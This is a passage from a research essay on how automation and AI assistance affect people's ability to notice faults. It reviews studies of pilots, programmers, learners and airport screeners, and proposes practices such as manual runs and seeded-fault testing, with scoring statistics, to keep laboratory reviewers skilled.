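This suggests that laboratory automation could leave people able to doubt a result but worse at explaining it. The A-Lab team, for example, spotted some poor fits but did not recognise that the disordered compounds that caused them were already known. A laboratory that counted only how often people raised doubts would miss this weakness.

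The airspeed fault resembles the camera that reads every contact angle 5° too high. Cross-checking the displays could not reveal the true speed because they all depended on the same blocked sensors. The pilots had to work out what was happening from other evidence, such as engine thrust and the angle of the nose. Half of them received at least four warnings of an approaching stall before they resolved the problem.

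About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something unrelated. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and received more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their reasoning skills if they continue to follow the flight in their heads while the automation flies the plane.

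The experiment does not establish that explanation, though it is plausible. Pilots who struggle to navigate may also be more easily distracted, and correlations based on 16 people are imprecise. The pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. Mengelkoch and colleagues did measure loss in an experiment published in 1971. They trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' control of the aircraft had lasted well, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. These trainees had stopped flying altogether, however, whereas Casner's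 pilots still watched the automation fly the aircraft.

### Programmers who learn with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning a skill, whereas the colonoscopy and pilot studies mainly tested people who already had one. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

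The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the available marks, although Shen and Tamkin report the difference as 17%. It did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, while those with AI encountered one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by encountering and fixing these errors themselves. Some errors forced them to understand how Trio works, and the quiz tested the same ideas. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the worry that trainees in automated laboratories will not learn what faults look like.

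The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How people used AI | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
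| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who used AI to find their errors scored lowest, below those who had it write everything. But people chose how to use AI, and the groups are tiny. The programmers who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with, and so would have done well anyway.

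The experiment is good evidence that AI help can reduce what people learn from a task, but it does not show that they will lack the skill later. It lasted about an hour, and the participants had no reason to remember Trio afterwards. Someone who needed the library for a job might have learned it over the following week.

### Other experiments on skill after AI use

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked adults to solve fraction problems. Some participants had an AI assistant that knew the answers, which the researchers later removed without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had not. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed more weak performers from the group without AI and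 may have exaggerated the gap. When they fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people, the scores were 71% for the AI group and 77% for the group without AI.

Most of the second group's loss came from people who asked the AI mainly for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. Adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes, so these results probably reflect missed practice or less effort rather than deskilling.

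Smaller programming experiments show a similar pattern. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on a coding exercise, and 26 without it scored 69%. Right after the session, 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the other students, who also did better on two later quizzes. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers many programming studies, found significant learning gains only when students could still use AI during the test.

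AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance could more easily explain that difference (p = 0.068). Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found a modest benefit of 0.19 standard deviations. Karny and colleagues (2024) detected no lasting effect either way in their experiment. According to the review *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), AI helped people while they were using it, but their skill afterwards was not measurably better or worse.

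These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider how much of the thinking people did themselves. Most of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes's experiment asked for explanations. The 9% who had AI do the work submitted better essays at first, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, especially if they had done less of the reasoning themselves. People chose how much help to request in both experiments, so part of the difference may come from existing differences between them rather than from the AI.

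Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may know enough to learn from a draft by comparing it with what they would have written.

Few of these experiments tested whether people could recognise something false, which is closer to spotting an anomaly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes one that did. AI helped people judge claims while they were using it, but over several weeks they became less accurate at judging new claims straight after using it. This evidence is too limited to show whether AI makes people worse at checking.

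### How far these results apply to scientists

The studies differ from one another, and from laboratory work, in ways that affect how well people learn to notice faults.

| | How often there is something to find | When people learn that they missed it | Main kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | In roughly a quarter of patients or more | Often years later, or never | Perceptual: recognising a growth |
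| Flying | Rarely | Within seconds or minutes | Inferential: comparing readings with the expected flight |
| Learning to program | Several times an hour | Usually when the code runs | Inferential: working out why the code fails |
| Automated laboratory | Usually unknown | From minutes to years later | Both |

The programming experiment resembles laboratory automation that interprets results more than automation that only handles samples. In the experiment, AI could do the reasoning that the programmers were supposed to learn. Software that identifies powders or solves crystal structures also takes over the interpretation, so a student who accepts its answers is in much the same position as a programmer who pastes in finished code. A pipetting robot leaves the biologist to interpret the result.

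Automation probably removes the most training where manual work exposes mistakes quickly. A programmer sees an error message seconds after running faulty code, and a chemist working by hand quickly sees a clogged line. But a chemist who misidentifies a powder may never find out, whether or not software helped. Where manual work doesn't expose mistakes quickly, people may need someone like Checkhov, the Russian physicist who taught the Glasgow group to distrust a steady reading.

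The colonoscopy results are harder to apply to laboratory work because adenomas are so common. If 2% of a laboratory's results are faulty, someone who reviews 20 a day will encounter a fault about once every two and a half days, and may miss it. With so little practice, scientists might lose the skill faster than the doctors, or they might never have been good at it. None of these studies measured how the rarity of faults affects skill loss.

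Some laboratory checks are perceptual, such as noticing that a droplet is badly lit or that a measured peak is missing from the model. Others are inferential, as when Clegg inferred a twinned crystal from conflicting clues and the team at the Advanced Photon Source inferred reversed magnets from an optimizer's settings. The study of pilots suggests that inferential skills may be more vulnerable. However, the skills that lasted in that study were reading instruments and controlling an aircraft. Recognising a bad image is a different skill, which researchers would need to test separately.

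Scientists usually have more time than pilots or Bainbridge's plant operators, and they can ask a colleague about a puzzling result. This should make a fading skill less dangerous, particularly for veterans who can refresh it by reading or practising. Extra time and colleagues help less if a scientist never learned what to look for.

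## Practices that keep the skill, and how to test whether they work

Laboratories can restore some of the practice that scientists lose to automation, and they can plant faults to test whether anyone still catches them. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from studies of people who are not scientists.

| Practice | What it should maintain | Who the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic runs by hand | Familiarity with the equipment and with ordinary results | People in a flight simulation, engineering students, trainee chemical technicians |
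| Training on cases where the automation fails | The habit of checking the software | Engineering students |
| Writing down the expected result beforehand | Expectations that a faulty result can violate | Students analysing invented data |
| Reproducing known results | The ability to tell a good measurement from a bad one | Physicists measuring sapphire |
| Rotating through maintenance and repairs | Knowledge of how equipment goes wrong | Staff and users of biofoundries |
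| Seeded faults (errors planted to see who catches them) | Attention, and a record of how well people do | Airport screeners, gravitational-wave physicists |

In March 2025 the US National Science Foundation supported a workshop on AI in astronomy, chemistry, materials research, mathematics and physics. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025), the resulting paper, favours self-driving laboratories but says they make hands-on experience even more necessary, because users must "establish intuition for how experiments work and go wrong". It also warns that students, especially undergraduates, tend to trust AI output too much, and recommends that graduate students learn to review AI results critically.

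These recommendations are expert judgement, drawn from surveys and discussions among the participants. Ferguson and colleagues do not say how much bench time is enough. They acknowledge that teachers lack established methods for using AI in education, and call for research into it.

### Running some experiments by hand

The simplest practice is to repeat a few of the machine's experiments by hand, from weighing the powder to interpreting the pattern. This should refresh the scientist's sense of what ordinary results look like.

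Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a brief return to manual control. People in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed. They caught few of the failures in the first 40 minutes. Some of them then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before handing the task back. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than a comparison group that never took over. The result was the same whether everyone in a group took over or only those who had been doing badly.

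People are unlikely to forget a skill in 40 minutes, so the manual period probably restored their attention or reminded them how the engines normally behaved. The experiment continued for only about 40 minutes afterwards, so it cannot show how long the benefit lasts or how often a laboratory would need to repeat the exercise.

Annette Kluge's group at Ruhr University Bochum has studied longer gaps. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. One group learned a fixed sequence of 13 steps, another learned steps that depended on the plant's temperature, and a third had to carry out two sequences at once. A week later, some students spent about half an hour on a refresher, which was either four practice runs with the manual, one test run without it, or written exercises such as finding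 errors in a start-up sequence. In the third week, everyone started the plant again without help.

| Refresher | Fixed steps | Steps that depended on conditions | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice runs | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test run | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

The table shows students' mistakes in the third week as a share of all possible mistakes. Students who practiced made the fewest mistakes on every task, but they also repeated the procedure four times, while those who took the test repeated it once. As a group, the three refreshers did not significantly reduce mistakes on the task with changing conditions.

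Students who had no refresher got much worse within two weeks. On the fixed sequence, their error rate rose from 11% to 53%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss, because the 11% comes from each student's best run and the 53% from their first attempt after the break.

Starting up a plant mostly requires remembering what to do next, and the studies of pilots suggest that people forget procedures faster than they forget how to control an aircraft. Noticing an unexplained peak in a diffraction pattern is a different task, so the refresher studies support regular practice in general but don't show how quickly this skill fades.

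*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that even small refreshers slow the loss of complex skills. Aviation, nuclear power and shipping already have mandatory refresher training. The people most like laboratory staff are the 24 trainee chemical technicians in *What should I do now?*, who refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality. They made fewer errors and responded faster, but they did not have to judge whether a measurement was right.

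Hand runs take time, but a laboratory can limit how many it does. At the A-Lab's original speed of 21 samples a day, repeating one in 100 by hand would mean one run about every five days. Each run would also give the laboratory a result to compare with the robot's. If the two disagree, someone has to find out why, and that person may learn more from the investigation than from the run itself.

### Training on cases where the automation fails

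People who have never seen a program fail may not check it, even if they have been warned that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested whether experiencing failures works better than a warning. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, a program raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair.

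All the students first practised finding faults without the program, and the researchers warned them that it could make mistakes. During training, the program then missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. In the 100-minute test that followed, it handled nine faults correctly before missing the tenth.

| | Trained with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
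| Overlooked the first fault the program missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second | 18% | 22% |

The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, so the other students seem to have learned much the same lesson from one failure during the test. A laboratory might prefer its staff to learn this in a training exercise, before they miss a fault and publish an error.

The training did not help with a different kind of failure at the end of the test, when the program detected a fault but gave the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% of the students followed its advice, and the two groups did about equally badly. A fifth of those who followed the advice had looked at all the readings that showed it was wrong. More checking would not have helped them, because they did not realise that the readings contradicted the diagnosis.

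Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which the program gave some students wrong diagnoses during training. These students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had received only a warning, but they did not look at the system more often when no alarm was on. In both experiments, people became wary of the function they had seen fail and kept trusting the other.

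A self-driving laboratory would therefore need training cases for each task its software performs. Someone who has seen the robot dispense too little liquid may still accept a wrong crystal structure. Useful cases for checking the software's interpretations include Clegg's twinned crystal, the A-Lab's disordered compounds and the RAISE readings recorded as 180°. Trainees should work from the original data without knowing which results are faulty, so the set must also include sound ones.

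Parasuraman and Manzey, who worked on these experiments, are less optimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Experts are prone to both. The experiments are compatible with this view, because experience of failures reduced some errors but even the trained students still made many. Complacency also arises mainly when several tasks compete for people's attention, so a laboratory may gain as much from giving reviewers fewer other duties as from training them.

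Training cases are easy to reuse, but someone must collect them and keep adding new ones. The best source would be data from failed runs, which laboratories often discard.

### Predictions, known results and repairs

Scientists can write down what they expect before they see a result. If Felin and colleagues are right that data look odd only against an expectation, this should make anomalies easier to notice. A written prediction also makes anomalies harder to explain away, because the scientist cannot later claim to have expected them. A prediction for a droplet might be a contact angle between 60° and 70° and a symmetrical outline. A prediction for a powder might list the peaks expected from the predicted ordering of atoms.

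A laboratory can also check whether the predictions are reliable. If a scientist gives ranges that should contain 90% of results, about 45 of 50 results should fall inside them. If only 30 do, the ranges are too narrow, and a result outside them is weak evidence of a fault.

The evidence for this practice is indirect, and some of it suggests that predictions can make anomalies easier to miss. In Yanai and Lercher's experiment, students with hypotheses were more likely to miss the gorilla. A scientist who has predicted an angle might likewise check the number and never look at the picture. The written prediction should therefore come with an instruction to plot the raw data and describe anything else that looks unusual. This takes several minutes per result, so a busy laboratory could do it only for a sample of results.

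Reproducing a known result gives trainees a reliable way to find out that they were wrong, which research rarely provides. The Glasgow physicists learned to distrust a steady reading partly because they knew from the Russian measurements that a higher one was possible. Without that target, they might have stopped at the first value that repeated. Some biofoundries already ask users to get a protocol working by hand before automating it, which could serve the same purpose if the expected outcome is known.

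The supervisor should keep the known value secret until the trainee has submitted a result and an estimate of its uncertainty. Otherwise the trainee may keep adjusting the equipment until the answer matches and then stop looking for errors. The supervisor also needs to be sure of the value, or the trainee may lose weeks, as the Glasgow group did with Checkhov's poor-quality sapphire. Even when the value is right, the exercise uses instrument time that could have produced new data.

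Maintenance gives people frequent experience of faults, and Bainbridge thought such experience kept operators in practice. A scientist who spends a week clearing lines, checking pumps and realigning cameras will see more failures than one who spends a year reading results. But facilities with expensive machines may reserve this work for core staff, as one of the biofoundries does.

Cheaper equipment is one way around this. Canty and colleagues describe "frugal twins", which are simplified, low-cost versions of automated systems. Researchers can develop and troubleshoot experiments on them before using a central facility. Some already serve as teaching tools. Trainees could take one apart, misalign it or run it with a leaking line without risking the main machine.

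Rotating scientists through maintenance also has limits. A scientist who learns to recognise a failing pump may be no better at recognising a misidentified powder. Scientists will also learn less from a week of maintenance as equipment becomes more reliable.

### Fake threats in airport luggage

Airports have used seeded faults for years. A system called threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and the system immediately shows them whether the threat was fake. The added images make threats more common, which should help because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The system also gives the airport a score for each screener.

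Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million such events involving 728 screeners at a European airport. The system added a fake threat to 2.9% of the images. The researchers checked whether the scores were meaningful by comparing them with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint.

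Screeners who found more fake threats also did better in the covert tests. A fake-threat score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so the score overstated how well they would detect real threats.

The fakes may have been too easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way. In some images a threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Problems appeared in 65% of the images showing loose items in a tray and 8% of those showing a bag. Screeners could learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons.

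The scores also became less useful over time. As the average hit rate rose above 90%, the screeners' scores bunched together near the top. In the first six months, it took 93 fake threats per person to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. In the last six months, it took 189. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. They recommend replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) similarly recommends a large library that represents the threats screeners need to find.

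The airport had no usable record of false alarms, because the system did not separate mistakes from bags rejected for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. A higher hit rate could therefore mean that screeners had become better at recognising threats or just more willing to reject bags. The data also can't show whether fake threats keep screeners' skill from fading, because every screener saw them.

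### The fake signal in LIGO's data

The best-known seeded test of working scientists took place at LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. Before LIGO and its European partner Virgo had detected a wave, their scientists agreed to let a few colleagues secretly move the mirrors to imitate one. The details would go into a sealed envelope, which would be empty if no signal had been faked.

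On 16 September 2010, LIGO tested its scientists with a strong fake signal, without telling them it was fake. According to LIGO's account of the exercise, those on duty recognised the signal within minutes, and teams spent the next six months checking it. They estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence once in 7,000 years, searched for faults that could affect detectors thousands of kilometres apart, and asked astronomers to look for an afterglow. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. They learned that the signal was fake in March 2011, when they opened an envelope containing the answer in front of about 300 people.

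The scientists had found the signal but got some of its properties wrong. They thought it came from two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, while their colleagues had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star somewhere else. Within hours they traced the differences to the software that had created the fake, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a wrong sign for one of the detectors. Nobody had planted these two faults, and the scientists found them only after they could compare their answer with the one in the envelope.

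This was a realistic test because the scientists used their normal methods and had a strong reason to get the answer right. Another benefit, according to a 2017 LIGO talk, was that whatever a scientist believed, the possibility of a fake signal gave "him or her reason to doubt it". Scientists who hoped for a Nobel Prize had to consider that the signal might be fake, and those who assumed it was fake had to consider that it might be real.

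But one planted signal cannot measure how often scientists catch faults. LIGO also tested hundreds of people working together for months, so the result is weak evidence of how well one scientist would do in a routine review of a robot's output. And the signal imitated a discovery that theory predicted, so spotting it is different from noticing an instrument fault that nobody expects.

Seeding can also make people doubt real discoveries. When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, many, perhaps all, of the scientists who knew about it assumed it was another fake, according to a LIGO technical note. They had to rule out an unauthorised fake. A scientist in a laboratory that often plants faults might dismiss a genuine anomaly in the same way.

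A planted signal can be mistaken for a real one years later if nobody records it. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) used modern software to search LIGO's old data and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce such a convincing signal less than once in a billion years. They had already removed every documented test signal and checked LIGO's internal records for others. They then found that someone had moved a mirror to create the signal and that the public list of tests omitted it. They could tell only because LIGO had kept the data from the channel that controlled the mirror.

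### A seeded-fault programme for one laboratory

Suppose eight scientists review the work of a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders and identifies them by X-ray diffraction. The laboratory decides to plant 20 faults every six months. The faults should resemble real ones, and people should be able to discover them from the data they normally have.

| Planted fault | How to plant it | What should reveal it |
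|---|---|---|
| Overlooked impurity | Add some chromium oxide to a sample and leave it out of the fitted model | Measured peaks that the model does not explain |
| Known compound reported as new | Label a disordered compound as its ordered version | Missing peaks that the ordering should cause |
| Badly mounted sample | Place the sample slightly too high | Shifted peaks, including those of a reference material mixed into the sample |
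| Short measure | Use half the intended amount of one ingredient | Leftovers of the other ingredients |
| Failed measurement stored as a result | Replace a scan with background noise and report a poor yield | No peaks at all in the raw data |
| Badly chosen experiment | Propose a temperature at which an ingredient would evaporate | The recipe and the results of earlier runs |

No planted fault should endanger anyone or damage equipment. The unsuitable recipe, for example, must go to a scientist for approval and never to the robot.

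Before using a fault to test its scientists, the laboratory should tell two specialists what the fault is and ask them to find it in the raw data. If they can't, the laboratory's sensors don't capture the fault, and it can't be used for the test. The laboratory should also record how much time each reviewer had and which files they opened. These records help distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of time or a failure to look.

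Planted faults must not influence real research, so they should appear only in the reviewer's copy of the results while the optimizer continues with the true ones. Deliberately faulty samples should be extra ones, made outside the real search.

Two people should plan the faults and take no part in the reviews. Before planting each fault, they should record the sample number, the time, the original file and what they changed, and keep copies of this log in two places. The original data should stay in a read-only file. The laboratory's software should block any planted result from entering a paper, a public database or the training data for another program. The planners should reveal every fault by a fixed date, or sooner if someone is about to act on the planted result.

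LIGO's public data centre, GWOSC, offers a model for recording planted results. Its *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* lists the exact times of the hidden signals and tests from the 2009–2010 run, so later researchers can exclude them. A chemistry laboratory has another reason to keep such a list, since without it a planted result that reached a database would be hard to distinguish from the fabricated crystal structures that journals retracted.

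### Scoring the results

Pilots in Casner's experiment nearly always noticed an instrument fault but often failed to diagnose it, so the laboratory should score more than whether a reviewer called the result suspect. It can also record whether the reviewer found the cause and whether they kept the result out of the next analysis.

It also needs sound results for comparison. Suppose specialists check 100 ordinary results and confirm that nothing is wrong with them. The laboratory can then calculate the reviewers' sensitivity and criterion as well as their hit rate. Here is how two successive periods might look:

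| | First six months | Second six months |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults called suspect | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Sound results called suspect | 5 of 100 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.17 | 1.88 |
| Criterion, c | 0.56 | −0.10 |

The scientists had become much more willing to object to results but were, if anything, slightly worse at telling faulty results from sound ones. A laboratory that counted only the faulty results they caught would wrongly conclude that they had improved.

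Twenty faults give only a rough estimate. If p is the share caught, n the number of faults and z = 1.96, a common formula for the 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 faults caught out of 20, this becomes (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, so the scientists might be catching anywhere from about 48% to 85% of such faults.

Detecting a change takes many more faults. Suppose the true hit rate falls from 80% to 60%, and the laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The number of faults it needs in each period is approximately

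n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 78

So the laboratory needs to plant about 80 faults before the change and 80 after it. At 20 every six months, each period would last two years. If the laboratory instead planted faults in 3% of its results, about the rate at the airport, it would need roughly 2,700 results per period. The A-Lab could have produced that many in about four months at its original speed.

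The calculation assumes that each fault is an independent test, so it understates the uncertainty when the same eight people review all the faults. The faults in the two periods must also be equally difficult, and reviewers should not see the same ones twice. Several laboratories could reach 80 faults sooner by sharing a library and pooling their scores.

Scores for individual scientists would be even less reliable. The airport needed about 100 fake threats per person for a reliability of 0.7. If planted faults in a laboratory worked equally well, 20 per person would give

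(0.2 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.32

Only about a third of the variation in scores would then reflect real differences between scientists. A laboratory should not use such scores to decide whom to promote or retrain.

The same method can test the other practices. The laboratory could randomly choose half of its reviewers to do monthly hand runs and give everyone the same planted faults. If the hand runs help, that half should develop higher sensitivity. Comparing the two groups over the same period avoids mistaking the effect of a change in equipment for the effect of the hand runs. Eight people are too few for a convincing trial, however many faults each sees, so this test would also require several laboratories.

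### Costs, the wrong skills and better detectors

Planting the faults probably takes less time than investigating the extra false alarms such a programme could cause. If each fault takes two hours to prepare and document, 20 will take 40 hours. But if the programme also makes reviewers more suspicious, and their false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, they would raise 150 more false alarms over 1,000 sound results. Investigating these at four hours each would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. A laboratory choosing a drug candidate might accept the extra work, while one screening thousands of recipes might prefer to repeat only its best results.

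Scientists may also practise the wrong skill. The students who had seen the program miss faults were no better at catching its wrong diagnoses. People who repeatedly see the same planted faults may learn to spot only those. A monthly session of weighing powders will probably do little for someone whose job is to judge diffraction patterns. The laboratory should therefore identify the errors it most needs people to catch and choose practice that involves the same evidence and judgement.

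For many faults, a laboratory should spend its money on better detectors rather than on practice for its scientists. A pressure sensor will detect a clogged pipette more reliably than a scientist who has practised pipetting, and it works all night. Canty and colleagues write that self-driving laboratories need routine testing and quality control to keep the public's trust, along with control experiments for each new study. A laboratory that does not yet run control samples should probably start there.

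Seeded faults can also help a laboratory decide whether to spend money on sensors or training, because it can test its software on the same faults. Suppose the software catches 12 of 20 faults, and people catch three of the eight it misses. A new sensor that would catch five of those eight is a better purchase than more training, unless the training would improve detection by at least as much. If the software mainly misses faults of interpretation, such as a known compound reported as new, another sensor may not help.

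This comparison is biased in favour of detectors. Somebody had to think of each planted fault, and a laboratory can often build a check for a fault it has thought of. Human judgement should matter most for faults nobody foresaw, such as the reversed magnets at the Advanced Photon Source. Asking outsiders to invent some of the faults would reduce the bias. The laboratory could also record the real faults it discovers, including how long each went unnoticed and whether a sensor, a program or a person found it.
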